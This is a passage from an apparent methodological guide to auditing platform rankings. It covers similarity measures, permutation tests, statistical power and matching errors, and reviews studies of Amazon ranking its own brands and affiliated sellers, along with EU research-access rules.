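| Kendall's tau | Are the shared products in the same order? | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| RBO (p = 0.8) | Does a shopper who starts at the top see the same products? | 0.61 | 0.49 |
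| nDCG (phone page) | How close is the page to listing the most expensive products first? | 0.82 | 0.97 |

An auditor who used only the first two measures would miss the change, although the most expensive lamp now heads the page.

The reverse happened at Priceline in 2014, where the order of the hotels changed a lot but nDCG barely changed. At Sears, the results depended on the measure. Real participants were shown cheaper products near the top than appeared there in the bare searches, but where the same product had two prices, participants on average saw the higher one.

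### Unequal lengths, ties and ads

If the phone page had shown only its first three lamps, cutting the reference page to three would raise the Jaccard index from 3/5 to 1, because both pages would then contain only A, B and C. Comparing lists of equal length is fairer, as with Home Depot's longer iPhone pages, but cutting a list discards data. RBO can use lists of different lengths, but the result is less certain. For the three-lamp page, it could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.72.

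If an auditor asks a chatbot the same question ten times and ranks products by how often they appear in the answers, many will tie. Corsi and Urbano warn that breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order, makes two lists look too similar, because the rule puts tied products in the same order on both. Breaking ties at random adds noise. One of their versions of RBO instead averages over all possible orders of the tied products.

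Sponsored results can hide agreement between organic ones. If two pages show the same five organic lamps, each below a different ad, counting the ads lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. RBO falls further, to 0.58, because the ads occupy the top slot. The 2014 study left sponsored listings out, which suits a test of the ranking algorithm. Claims about what customers see need to include the ads, so it's best to report both versions. The auditor also needs a rule for counting a product that appears both as an ad and as an organic result.

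### The account as the unit of analysis

Twenty queries on ten days from one account are not 200 independent observations, as Expedia's buckets showed. If r is the correlation between any two of an account's n pages, the pages carry as much information about accounts in general as

n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 200 pages are worth fewer than ten.

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) showed in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that treating ads shown to the same browser as independent can produce false positives. In each of 20 runs, they started ten new browsers, had five visit websites about cars, and collected up to 50 Google ads from each browser. They then repeated the experiment without the car websites, so that the two groups of browsers differed only by chance. A chi-square test, which assumes the ads are independent, still found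 a significant difference in 12 of 20 runs. Three tests that compared whole browsers each found a significant difference in one run, about what a 5% threshold should produce.

In large studies too, the sample size for a comparison between conditions is the number of accounts. Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts for their audit of X, but verification failures left them with 826. Those accounts produced 9,733 daily observations, but the sample size is still 826. It also matters which accounts failed. The team chose names to fit each account's assigned gender, so if X had rejected one gender's accounts more often, the remaining groups might no longer have been comparable.

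A browser label can change from one search to the next, so an auditor can toss a coin before every search to decide which of two accounts carries it. The right unit for the test is then the coin toss rather than the account. This doesn't work for purchase histories, which can't be added to an account and removed between searches.

### Relabelling the accounts

A permutation test shows how unusual a difference would be if the treatment had no effect. It works as follows:

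1. Create nearly identical accounts and assign them at random to the treatment or the reference group.
2. Reduce each account's pages to one number, such as the average price of its top ten lamps.
3. Calculate the difference between the two groups' averages.
4. Swap the labels "treatment" and "reference" between accounts in every possible way that keeps the group sizes the same, and recalculate the difference each time.
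5. Count the labellings that give a difference at least as large as the real one, and divide by the number of all labellings. The result is the p-value.

If the treatment does nothing, the labels are arbitrary, and the real labelling should not stand out from the rest.

For example, three phone accounts have average prices of $52, $49 and $47, and three desktop accounts have $48, $45 and $44. The phone average is $3.67 higher. Of the 20 ways to label three of the six accounts as phone accounts, only the real one and the one that swaps the $47 and $48 accounts put the phone average ahead by at least this much. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, so a phone average at least this far ahead would occur one time in ten if device type had no effect.

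The number of accounts limits how small the p-value can get:

| Accounts per group | Possible labellings | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.004 |

With two accounts in each group, no difference can be significant at the 5% level, no matter how large it is or how many queries the accounts run. A design with one reference account, one twin and one treatment account has the same problem. Tschantz and colleagues calculate that three browsers can't produce a p-value below 1/6. The twin still gives a useful estimate of the noise, but a significance test needs more accounts.

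The permutation test is valid even when accounts influence each other. This matters because Tschantz and colleagues found that a browser running alone received a wider variety of ads than one running beside seven others. The test also works when the platform randomly assigns accounts to buckets, because changing an account's label leaves its results, including any bucket effects, unchanged.

### Blocks and pairs

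Few auditors can run 50 accounts at once. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) could run only ten browsers at a time, so they ran successive blocks and assigned the treatment at random within each. When they relabelled browsers, they swapped labels only within a block, so they compared only browsers that had run at the same time. Two blocks with two accounts per group have 6 × 6 = 36 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028. With many blocks, there are too many labellings to check them all, so a program checks a random sample.

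A matched pair is the smallest block that can be randomized. The auditor creates two accounts on the same day with the same settings, tosses a coin to decide which gets the treatment, and records the difference between their results. If the treatment has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of signs, so if the treatment account gets the more expensive page in all five, the one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031.

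Five pairs allow fewer labellings than two unpaired groups of five, but they remove differences between pairs, such as account age, from the noise. Each pair has to consist of new accounts, not the same two accounts on another day.

### Would other queries give the same answer?

A permutation test of accounts doesn't show whether a finding depends on the chosen queries. To estimate that, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a bootstrap that resampled their 117 shopping questions. A bootstrap of this kind draws 117 questions at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the result. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. In their study, ChatGPT's API displayed sources 9.7 percentage points more often than its website did, with an interval from 3.4 to 16.0 points.

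All repeats of a question have to stay together in the draw, for the same reason that an account's pages do. The wording of a question also matters. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, asked four AI systems to recommend restaurants, cafés and bars in two areas of Bali. Perplexity's lists of venues had an average Jaccard index of 0.40 across word-for-word repeats of a question and 0.19 across questions with the same meaning but different wording. An audit that uses only one wording per topic can therefore misjudge how the system treats the topic, even with many repeats.

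### How many accounts an audit needs

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, reports simulations of small audits with one model, one prompt and five runs in each of two conditions. Even for a large effect, the tests' power was only 15% to 23%, so a null result from such an audit would be very weak evidence that the conditions don't differ.

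For a comparison of averages, a common rule of thumb for 80% power at the 5% level is

accounts per group ≈ 16 × (σ/Δ)²

Δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ is the standard deviation of the accounts' averages. More queries can reduce σ, but only up to a point. Suppose accounts differ from each other by a standard deviation of $2 for lasting reasons, and random noise adds $10 on each page. The auditor wants to detect a difference of $2:

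| Pages per account | σ | Accounts needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.00 | 36 |
| 200 | $2.12 | 18 |
| Unlimited | $2.00 | 16 |

Going from 20 to 200 pages halves the number of accounts needed. After that, more pages hardly help.

Choosing a better measure can help more than collecting extra data. In the experiment with car websites, Tschantz and colleagues detected the effect in 18 of 20 runs when they counted each browser's ads containing words such as "BMW", but in none when they recorded only whether a browser had seen any such ad. They recommend choosing the measure in a pilot study, before collecting the main data.

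### Many comparisons

The 2014 team compared daily averages over several weeks, which removes one-day flukes. If it had instead treated each of its 360 or more plots as a separate test at the 5% level, about 18 would have looked significant (360 × 0.05) even if no shop had personalized anything.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 360 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.00014. Five accounts per group can't reach that, because their smallest possible p-value is 0.004. The test would need eight accounts per group, which allow 12,870 labellings.

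The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings instead of trying to prevent every false alarm. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its position / m, and reports that result and all those before it. Pitenin applied this correction to nine factors that might explain why AI systems recommend a venue. The result for recent reviews would have been significant if tested alone, but its corrected p-value was 0.054, so Pitenin reported it only as suggestive.

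Datta and colleagues avoided the problem by splitting their data. Their software searched one part for any pattern that separated the two groups of browsers, then tested only that pattern on the other part. In a May experiment, they found that browsers with their gender set to female received fewer ads for a coaching service that promised high salaries. Three related experiments in July were inconclusive, so the finding is good evidence of what happened in the May experiment but not of a lasting practice.

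### Products that the software fails to match

All these calculations assume that the auditor's software recognises the same product on both pages. If it misses matches at random, the reference account looks less like both its twin and the treatment account, and much of the error cancels when the auditor subtracts the noise. An error that affects one comparison more than the other is more dangerous. If a shop shortens product titles on phones and the software fails to match one lamp in ten, a phone page and a desktop page showing the same ten lamps have a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. The two desktop pages still score 1, so the error looks like an effect of the phone.

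Pitenin's audit shows how much name-matching errors can change a result. It compared the names in 2,208 AI answers with a list of 4,776 venues, partly to test whether a listing in Foursquare's open database helps a venue get recommended. At first, the odds of a recommendation were 70% higher for listed venues than for others, after accounting for other factors (odds ratio 1.70, statistically significant). After Pitenin improved the name matching and reanalyzed the same answers, the odds ratio was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.13, which is compatible with no effect.

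The original software had missed more recommendations of venues that were not on Foursquare. This can distort the odds ratio. Suppose the AI systems recommend 20 of 100 listed venues and 20 of 100 unlisted ones. If the software recognises 19 of the recommended listed venues but only 12 of the recommended unlisted ones, the odds ratio is (19/81)/(12/88) ≈ 1.72, although the true ratio is 1.

A second error came from how Pitenin compiled the list of venues. Pitenin added seventy venues only after an AI system had named them, using a lookup that didn't request their opening hours. Venues without listed hours therefore seemed more likely to be recommended, and this false result remained statistically significant after the correction for multiple comparisons. A shop audit could make the same mistake if it looked up extra details only for products that appeared on the treatment account's page.

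Matching products by the shop's own product number avoids most naming problems, but not across different shops or in chatbot answers. In those cases, the auditor can check a sample of matches by hand, with extra cases from the least certain ones, and report the error rate separately for each account type or interface.

### Design choices and preregistration

Even with perfect matching, the measured overlap between the lamp pages depends on the cut-off. Their Jaccard index is 0 for the first result, 0.33 for the first two, 1 for the first three and 0.67 for all five. An auditor who tried every cut-off and published only one could report that the pages showed the same products or that they had none in common.

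In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) studied the effect of such choices by building a simulation of Twitter from volunteers' data. They audited it in several ways, varying the number of accounts a user follows and how many posts the user reads per session. The ranking rule was the same for everyone, so any differences in the conclusions came from the audit's design. The algorithm appeared to amplify the mainstream right more than the mainstream left when they averaged over all users, but grouping users by political leaning showed that it favoured posts that matched each user's own views.

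The two researchers note that platforms' secrecy leads auditors to make "somewhat arbitrary methodological decisions", such as whether a test account watches a whole video or a few seconds of it. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand also conclude in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that valid audits of YouTube require many such decisions, each with its own drawbacks. Pitenin adds that auditors rarely justify these choices in print, so readers can't tell whether another reasonable choice would have changed the result.

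One remedy is to run the analysis with several reasonable settings and publish all the results. Another is preregistration, in which auditors publish their hypotheses, queries, measures and tests before collecting data. Pitenin did this, which matters because the study's funder, Norly, sells tools for improving restaurants' visibility in AI answers. Pitenin also reported departing from the plan by leaving three hypotheses untested for lack of data and replacing a statistical model that failed to run properly.

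Preregistration didn't prevent the matching error, and a vague plan still leaves room for choice. Pitenin had promised at least 95% accuracy in extracting venue names from the answers but had not said how to measure it. The software met that target if accuracy means the share of extracted names that were correct (97.6%), but missed it if accuracy means the share of answers with every name right (84%, or 91.5% after repairs). Pitenin reported all three figures. A plan for a shop audit should be specific enough that two people would calculate the same number from the same saved pages, so it should set in advance the cut-off, the treatment of ads and product variants, the rule for missing pages, and the number of accounts.

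## From a measured difference to a claim about the platform

An audit can lead to three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that results differ by more than noise, which an auditor can support with a reference account and its twin. A stronger claim is that a particular feature, such as the device, causes the difference, which requires enough treatment accounts for a significance test. The strongest is that the platform improperly favours someone, which paired accounts can't establish on their own. If phone users see more expensive lamps, the shop may be exploiting them, or it may have noticed that they buy more expensive lamps, and the accounts would show the same difference in both cases.

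The best-studied accusation of this kind is self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products, or sellers tied to it, above comparable offers from others. Amazon sells batteries, bin bags and T-shirts under names such as Amazon Basics and Solimo, which appear in the same search results as competing brands. If Amazon put its own batteries at the top for everybody, all of an auditor's accounts would show them there, and the accounts would differ only by noise. The auditor therefore has to compare products instead of accounts. Nobody outside Amazon can randomly assign which batteries are an Amazon brand, as an auditor can with which accounts report a Mac. Amazon's batteries also differ from others in price, reviews and delivery, and any of these could explain their rank.

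### A crawl of popular searches

For *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results*, The Markup crawled Amazon's US site in January 2021, running 11,342 popular searches while logged out and from Washington, D.C. It then analysed the 3,492 searches whose first page included Amazon's own brands or brands sold only on Amazon.

| Type of product | Share of all places | Share of top places |
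|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and exclusives | 5.8% | 19.5% |
| Sponsored products | 17.3% | 59.7% |
| Other brands | 76.9% | 20.8% |

Leaving out pages without an Amazon brand raises both figures in the first row. Across all 11,342 searches, Amazon's brands would have held about 6% of the top places and a little under 2% of all places, so their share of the top places would still have been more than three times their overall share.

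Amazon did not dispute the data. It replied that it does not favour its store brands through search, and that listings labelled "featured from our brands" are "merchandising placements" rather than search results. The distinction matters because 84% of the Amazon products in top places had that label. The other 16% held about 3% of all top places. That figure understates how Amazon's brands did in the ordinary ranking, because the labelled placements took top spots that the ranking would otherwise have filled. Still, the crawl is much better evidence that Amazon put its brands at the top of the page than that its ranking algorithm put them there. Shoppers saw the labelled products in the same grid as the others, without the word "sponsored".

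The Markup also trained a model to predict which of the first two unsponsored products came first. Using star ratings, number of reviews, whether a product was an Amazon brand and other features, the model was right 73.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.5% without the brand information and was 70.7% with that information alone. But being an Amazon brand may predict a product's placement without causing it. The model left out price, because pack sizes varied, and The Markup had no data on return rates and only limited data on clicks and sales. If Amazon's batteries were cheaper and sold better, a neutral ranking could have produced much the same pattern.

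### The searches of real shoppers

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, took more of these differences into account. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States to install a browser extension that recorded their searches for about six weeks. The data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results from 2022. The results could include delivery times and ads tailored to each participant.

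The researchers estimated how a product's rank depends on its features:

rank = α × Amazon brand + β × sponsored + effects of other features + effect of the search + error

"Amazon brand" and "sponsored" are 1 if they apply to a product and 0 if they don't. The other features include price, reviews, delivery speed, stock and how closely the title matches the search. Each search has its own effect in the model, so that products are compared only with others in the same results.

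Amazon's brands cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for other products in the same searches, and had more than twice as many ratings. They ranked about six places higher than other products before the researchers accounted for features like these, and about four places higher afterwards, so part of the advantage came from merits that shoppers could see.

To give a sense of scale, the researchers compared the remaining advantage with that of sponsored products. The result depended on the version of the analysis:

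| Analysis | Advantage of Amazon brands | Advantage of sponsored products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All results | 3.8 places | 6.6 places | 59% |
| Without special panels such as "Highly Rated" | 3.2 places | 6.0 places | 53% |
| Only searches that returned an Amazon brand | 2.9 places | 8.3 places | 35% |
| Chance of being in the top ten | 2.8 percentage points | 9.8 percentage points | 29% |

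This is the basis for their finding that Amazon's brands had 30% to 60% of the prominence given to sponsored products. They also checked whether shoppers' preference for familiar brands could explain the result. Major brands such as Duracell and Pampers had an advantage of less than one place in the rankings, which was not statistically significant.

### Merits that outsiders can't see

The main objection to these studies is that Amazon knows things about its products that auditors don't. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe how often shoppers click on or buy each product, and that these rates might justify the higher rank of Amazon's products.

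Suppose two packs of batteries have the same price, rating and delivery time, but 10% of the shoppers who see the Amazon pack buy it, compared with 5% for the other pack. A ranking that considered purchase rates and ignored brands would put Amazon's pack first. An auditor without the purchase rates would attribute its position to the brand. What the auditor measures is therefore

measured advantage = favouritism + effect of unobserved merit

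Adding purchase data doesn't fully solve the problem, because a high rank also produces sales and reviews. If Amazon had favoured its own batteries for years, they would have more reviews than their rivals. An auditor who treated those reviews as a legitimate reason for a high rank would count some of the past favouritism as merit. Adjusting for popularity can therefore understate favouritism, although leaving it out can overstate it.

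### Comparing a product with itself

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2023) defines self-preferencing as Amazon's products ranking higher than others with the same permitted attributes. Permitted attributes are those allowed to influence a product's rank, such as price and delivery, while whether Amazon supplies the product is a "protected" attribute that should not affect it. To decide which attributes to permit, Jürgensmeier and Skiera used the list of ranking factors that Amazon publishes under a 2019 EU regulation and a survey of 300 British shoppers, only 9% of whom said that the seller's identity influenced their choices.

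This division is partly a legal judgement. The two researchers treat eligibility for Prime delivery as a legitimate reason for a higher rank. But Amazon also sells delivery services to other sellers. Someone who suspects Amazon of favouring the sellers who buy those services would want the measurement to include the effect of Prime.

Instead of a product's rank in a single search, they measured its visibility across the whole shop:

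visibility = sum over all searches of (number of searches × chance of a click at the product's rank)

The study added up the clicks each product could expect across searches, then divided this by the total for all products. For example, a product might rank first in a search that people make 1,000 times a day, where the first result has a 30% chance of a click. It might also rank tenth in a search that people make 5,000 times a day, where the tenth result has a 2% chance. Its visibility before the division is 300 + 100 = 400 expected clicks a day. The data came from a company that ran a million searches a day on Amazon, and covered the German, French and British sites from May 2020 to January 2021.

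Jürgensmeier and Skiera followed 2,276 products whose default seller was sometimes Amazon and sometimes another company. Because they compared each product with itself, lasting differences in quality between products could not affect the result. Only one of eight samples showed a statistically significant advantage for Amazon, a 4.9% gain in visibility among French bestsellers. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive.

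The other results varied in precision. For bestsellers in all three countries combined, the estimate was 1.6%, with a 95% interval from about −4% to 8%, which rules out a large advantage. For batteries, the estimate was 24%, but the interval ran from about −11% to 73%, so we can learn very little from that sample. The method could also miss an effect if the ranking took a week or more to respond to a new default seller, because the default seller changed every three to four days on average.

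Their other study compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar store-brand products from other sellers. Amazon's products were about 10% less visible in the organic results. After the researchers adjusted for sales, reviews and other attributes, the gap grew to between 46% and 50%, depending on the country. Amazon Basics products sold better and had 4.5 times as many reviews, so the model predicted much higher rankings than they actually had. If earlier promotion had produced some of those sales and reviews, the adjustment overcorrected. Amazon Basics products also had 2.9 times the sponsored visibility of their rivals, which a test of organic results doesn't measure.

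Jürgensmeier and Skiera also compared how well products sell once they are ranked. If Amazon's batteries in third place sell 20 packs a day, while other brands in third place sell 30, Amazon's were probably ranked too high. An auditor can use this test without knowing every reason for a rank, but needs to know how many sales the rank produced. Outsiders rarely have this information, so the researchers used Amazon's public sales rankings as a substitute. They found no evidence of self-preferencing this way either.

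### A sudden change in October 2023

In *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, Waldfogel (2024) avoided the problem of unobserved merit by measuring a change in the advantage of Amazon's products. Any hidden merits of those products are unlikely to vanish within a month, so a sudden drop in the measured advantage suggests that Amazon changed how it treats its products.

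Waldfogel ran 100 searches a week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024, and collected over 8 million listings. At first, Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products with similar prices and ratings. In October 2023, the advantage fell to about 20 places. The drop occurred in the EU, the United States and elsewhere. Both figures are much larger than those from the 2022 panel, partly because Waldfogel included about 150 results per search and accounted for fewer features.

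Other brands served much the same purpose as a reference account. The positions of Anker, Logitech, Philips, Samsung and several others stayed roughly constant, so a general change to the ranking is unlikely to explain the drop. Amazon was also discontinuing some of its brands at the time, but Waldfogel found that products still on sale became less likely to appear in the results. About a quarter of the drop came from the same products ranking lower, and the rest from changes in which products appeared.

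The timing suggests that the change was a response to regulators. The EU had designated Amazon a "gatekeeper" under its Digital Markets Act in September 2023, and the FTC had sued the company the same month. But because the change was worldwide, there is no comparison group without this pressure, so the data can't show that regulators caused it.

They also do not show which ranking was fair. Amazon stated in March 2024 that its rankings were unbiased. Waldfogel argues that if this was true, the rankings must have favoured Amazon's own brands before October. The old positions may instead have reflected what customers wanted, and Amazon may then have begun to rank its brands too low. Waldfogel therefore interprets only the change as evidence about self-preferencing, not the 30 or 20 places themselves.

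### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used a browser extension to change which products shoppers saw. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The extension hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid an equal number of random products from another, and changed nothing for the control group. Participants chose products from categories such as batteries and socks. To make them choose seriously, the researchers sent one in three participants a product they had picked.

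The analysis covers 1,549 people. Hiding Amazon's brands reduced their share of the chosen products from 9% to 2%. Participants picked alternatives with similar prices and star ratings but fewer reviews, about 19,000 on average compared with 28,000 in the control group. They did not search more or visit other shops more often.

The experiment also helped separate a product's rank from its quality. When the extension hid a product, everything below it moved up, so the same pack of batteries could be sixth for some participants and fourth for others. The researchers used these shifts to estimate how much shoppers valued each product apart from its position, including for qualities missing from their data.

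Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than products with similar visible features. When the researchers accounted for the hidden appeal they had estimated, the gap fell by roughly half, to about two places. The rest could be favouritism, or it could reflect something their model missed, such as return rates. Participants did the shopping tasks when they enrolled, between June and early October 2023, so these figures mostly describe Amazon's ranking before the drop that Waldfogel found.

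Using a model, Farronato and colleagues estimate that removing Amazon's brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get beyond what they pay, by 5.5%, or 18 cents per search. Moving the brands down four places would reduce it by 0.33%, because some shoppers particularly like them. The experiment didn't vary prices, so the researchers took shoppers' average sensitivity to price from outside data on sellers' profit margins. The estimates also cover only the short run, before sellers could leave the market or introduce new products. The paper discloses that Fradkin was due to join Amazon in August 2025 and that the team had completed the research before the appointment.

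### Own brands in advertising slots

A platform can also promote its own brands through ads. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products on E-commerce Search* measured this with 41 queries on Amazon's Indian site and 60 on its competitor Flipkart. Own brands filled 15.2% of the advertising slots on Amazon's first page of results and 4.5% on Flipkart's. On Amazon, the share ranged from 2.9% for furniture to about 26% for home decor.

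Amazon had told an antitrust hearing that its own brands took up 2% to 3% of its advertising space. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Amazon's covered all the advertising space on its site, while the study's covered search results for 41 popular queries in India. But the study shows that own brands can be far more common on the pages shoppers look at most than across the site as a whole.

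Dash and colleagues used Amazon's organic recommendations as a benchmark. They collected over 100,000 recommendations from the pages of 5,352 battery products, 17 of them from Amazon brands. The average Amazon product appeared in 46 organic and 520 sponsored recommendations, compared with 11 and 9 for the average product from other brands. If the organic recommendations reflect what shoppers find relevant, Amazon advertised its batteries far more than one would expect from their relevance. But companies routinely advertise products that wouldn't otherwise get much attention. To call this unfair, an auditor would need to know whether Amazon's brands compete for ad slots on the same terms as everyone else, and the results pages don't show that.

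### Sellers tied to Amazon

When auditors study how a platform chooses the default seller, they can compare offers for the same product, so product quality doesn't differ between the offers. Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, studied more than 75,000 cases in India, the United States, Germany and France in which several sellers offered the same product. When Amazon, or one of its two affiliated sellers in India, was among them, it became the default seller in 80% to 88% of cases. In 12% to 29% of the cases where it became the default, it did not have the lowest price including delivery.

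Fast delivery or reliable service could justify a higher price, so the researchers asked 200 people to choose between the offers for 60 products. Participants preferred the Amazon offer 31% of the time, while Amazon's software had selected it for the same products about 80% of the time. This gap doesn't apply to Amazon's products in general, because the researchers had picked products for which Amazon won without the lowest price. The lack of seller ratings for Amazon may also have put participants off. Its offer was chosen by 20% to 28% of participants in the United States, Germany and France, where it has no ratings, compared with 54% in India, where its affiliated sellers do have them.

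The clearest evidence of unequal treatment in this study is a written policy, which doesn't have to be inferred from rankings. If a customer complains about a late delivery, Amazon may strike the complaint from the seller's rating, but only if the seller used Amazon's delivery services. A seller who shipped with FedEx gets no such relief, even if FedEx was equally to blame. In a survey in India, 54% of participants chose an offer from Amazon's affiliated sellers when they saw the official ratings, compared with 29% when the ratings included the struck complaints. Amazon can argue that sellers shouldn't be penalized for its delivery mistakes, but that doesn't explain why it still counts complaints about FedEx's mistakes against them.

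### When favouring is improper

Even a perfect measurement of favouritism wouldn't show that the favouritism is wrong. Supermarkets also give their own brands good shelf space. As Dash and colleagues explain, general EU competition law doesn't automatically prohibit a dominant company from favouring its own products. Authorities have to examine its effects on competition, which can be good or bad.

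The Digital Markets Act is stricter. Article 6(5) prohibits gatekeepers from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from others, even if they can show that the practice has benefits. The 2025 experiment's finding that demoting Amazon's brands would slightly hurt shoppers could matter in an ordinary competition case but would be no defence under Article 6(5). The two places that remained after the adjustment for hidden appeal would matter more there, because the dispute would be about whether the products were similar.

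Some accusations also concern what a company knew, which search results can't show. The FTC's lawsuit, for example, alleges that Amazon ranked its own products above ones it "knows are of better quality".

### What only inside data can settle

Amazon's published list of ranking factors doesn't show how much each one counts, so an outsider can't tell whether the formula includes a bonus for Amazon's own brands. Even seeing the formula might not be enough, because the formula could favour those brands indirectly, for example by giving a lot of weight to a delivery service they all use.

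With inside access, an auditor could pair products the way outside audits pair accounts. The auditor would copy a battery's catalogue entry, change only the brand's owner, and have the software rank both versions for the same searches. Both versions would have the same past purchase and return rates, so hidden differences in merit could not explain a difference in rank. Repeating the test with only the delivery service changed would reveal any indirect favouritism.

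A list of the platform's running experiments would show which group each account was in, how the software assigned accounts to groups, and which version was the normal one. Without such a list, outsiders had to guess at these details for Expedia and could not fully check Instacart's claim that it assigned prices at random.

### Access under EU law

The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission, but not researchers, demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms. Researchers have rights under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has special rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Dash and colleagues list Amazon, Google Shopping and Zalando among the companies covered as of April 2024.

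Under one of the two kinds of access in Article 40 of the DSA, researchers who meet certain conditions, including those at non-profit organisations, can get data that is already public on the platform. This could spare auditors some trouble with blocked crawlers, though it wouldn't show them anything a customer can't see.

Researchers can also apply for internal data through a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure. Detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. The preamble to the rules gives examples of data, including information used to personalize recommendations, results of A/B tests, and prices and quantities of goods. These include much of the data that outside audits lack.

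The research has to concern "systemic risks" in the EU. These include harm to consumer protection, but the law doesn't specifically mention unfair treatment of sellers. A project on whether rankings mislead shoppers would therefore fit more easily than one on sales lost by competing brands, and a project only about American shoppers wouldn't qualify.

A platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that providing it would endanger security or trade secrets. It could easily call its ranking formula a trade secret, for example. The platform must then propose another form of access or other data that would serve the purpose, and the regulator decides. For a study of self-preferencing, the results of an internal test that changed the position of the platform's own brands could be more useful than the formula.
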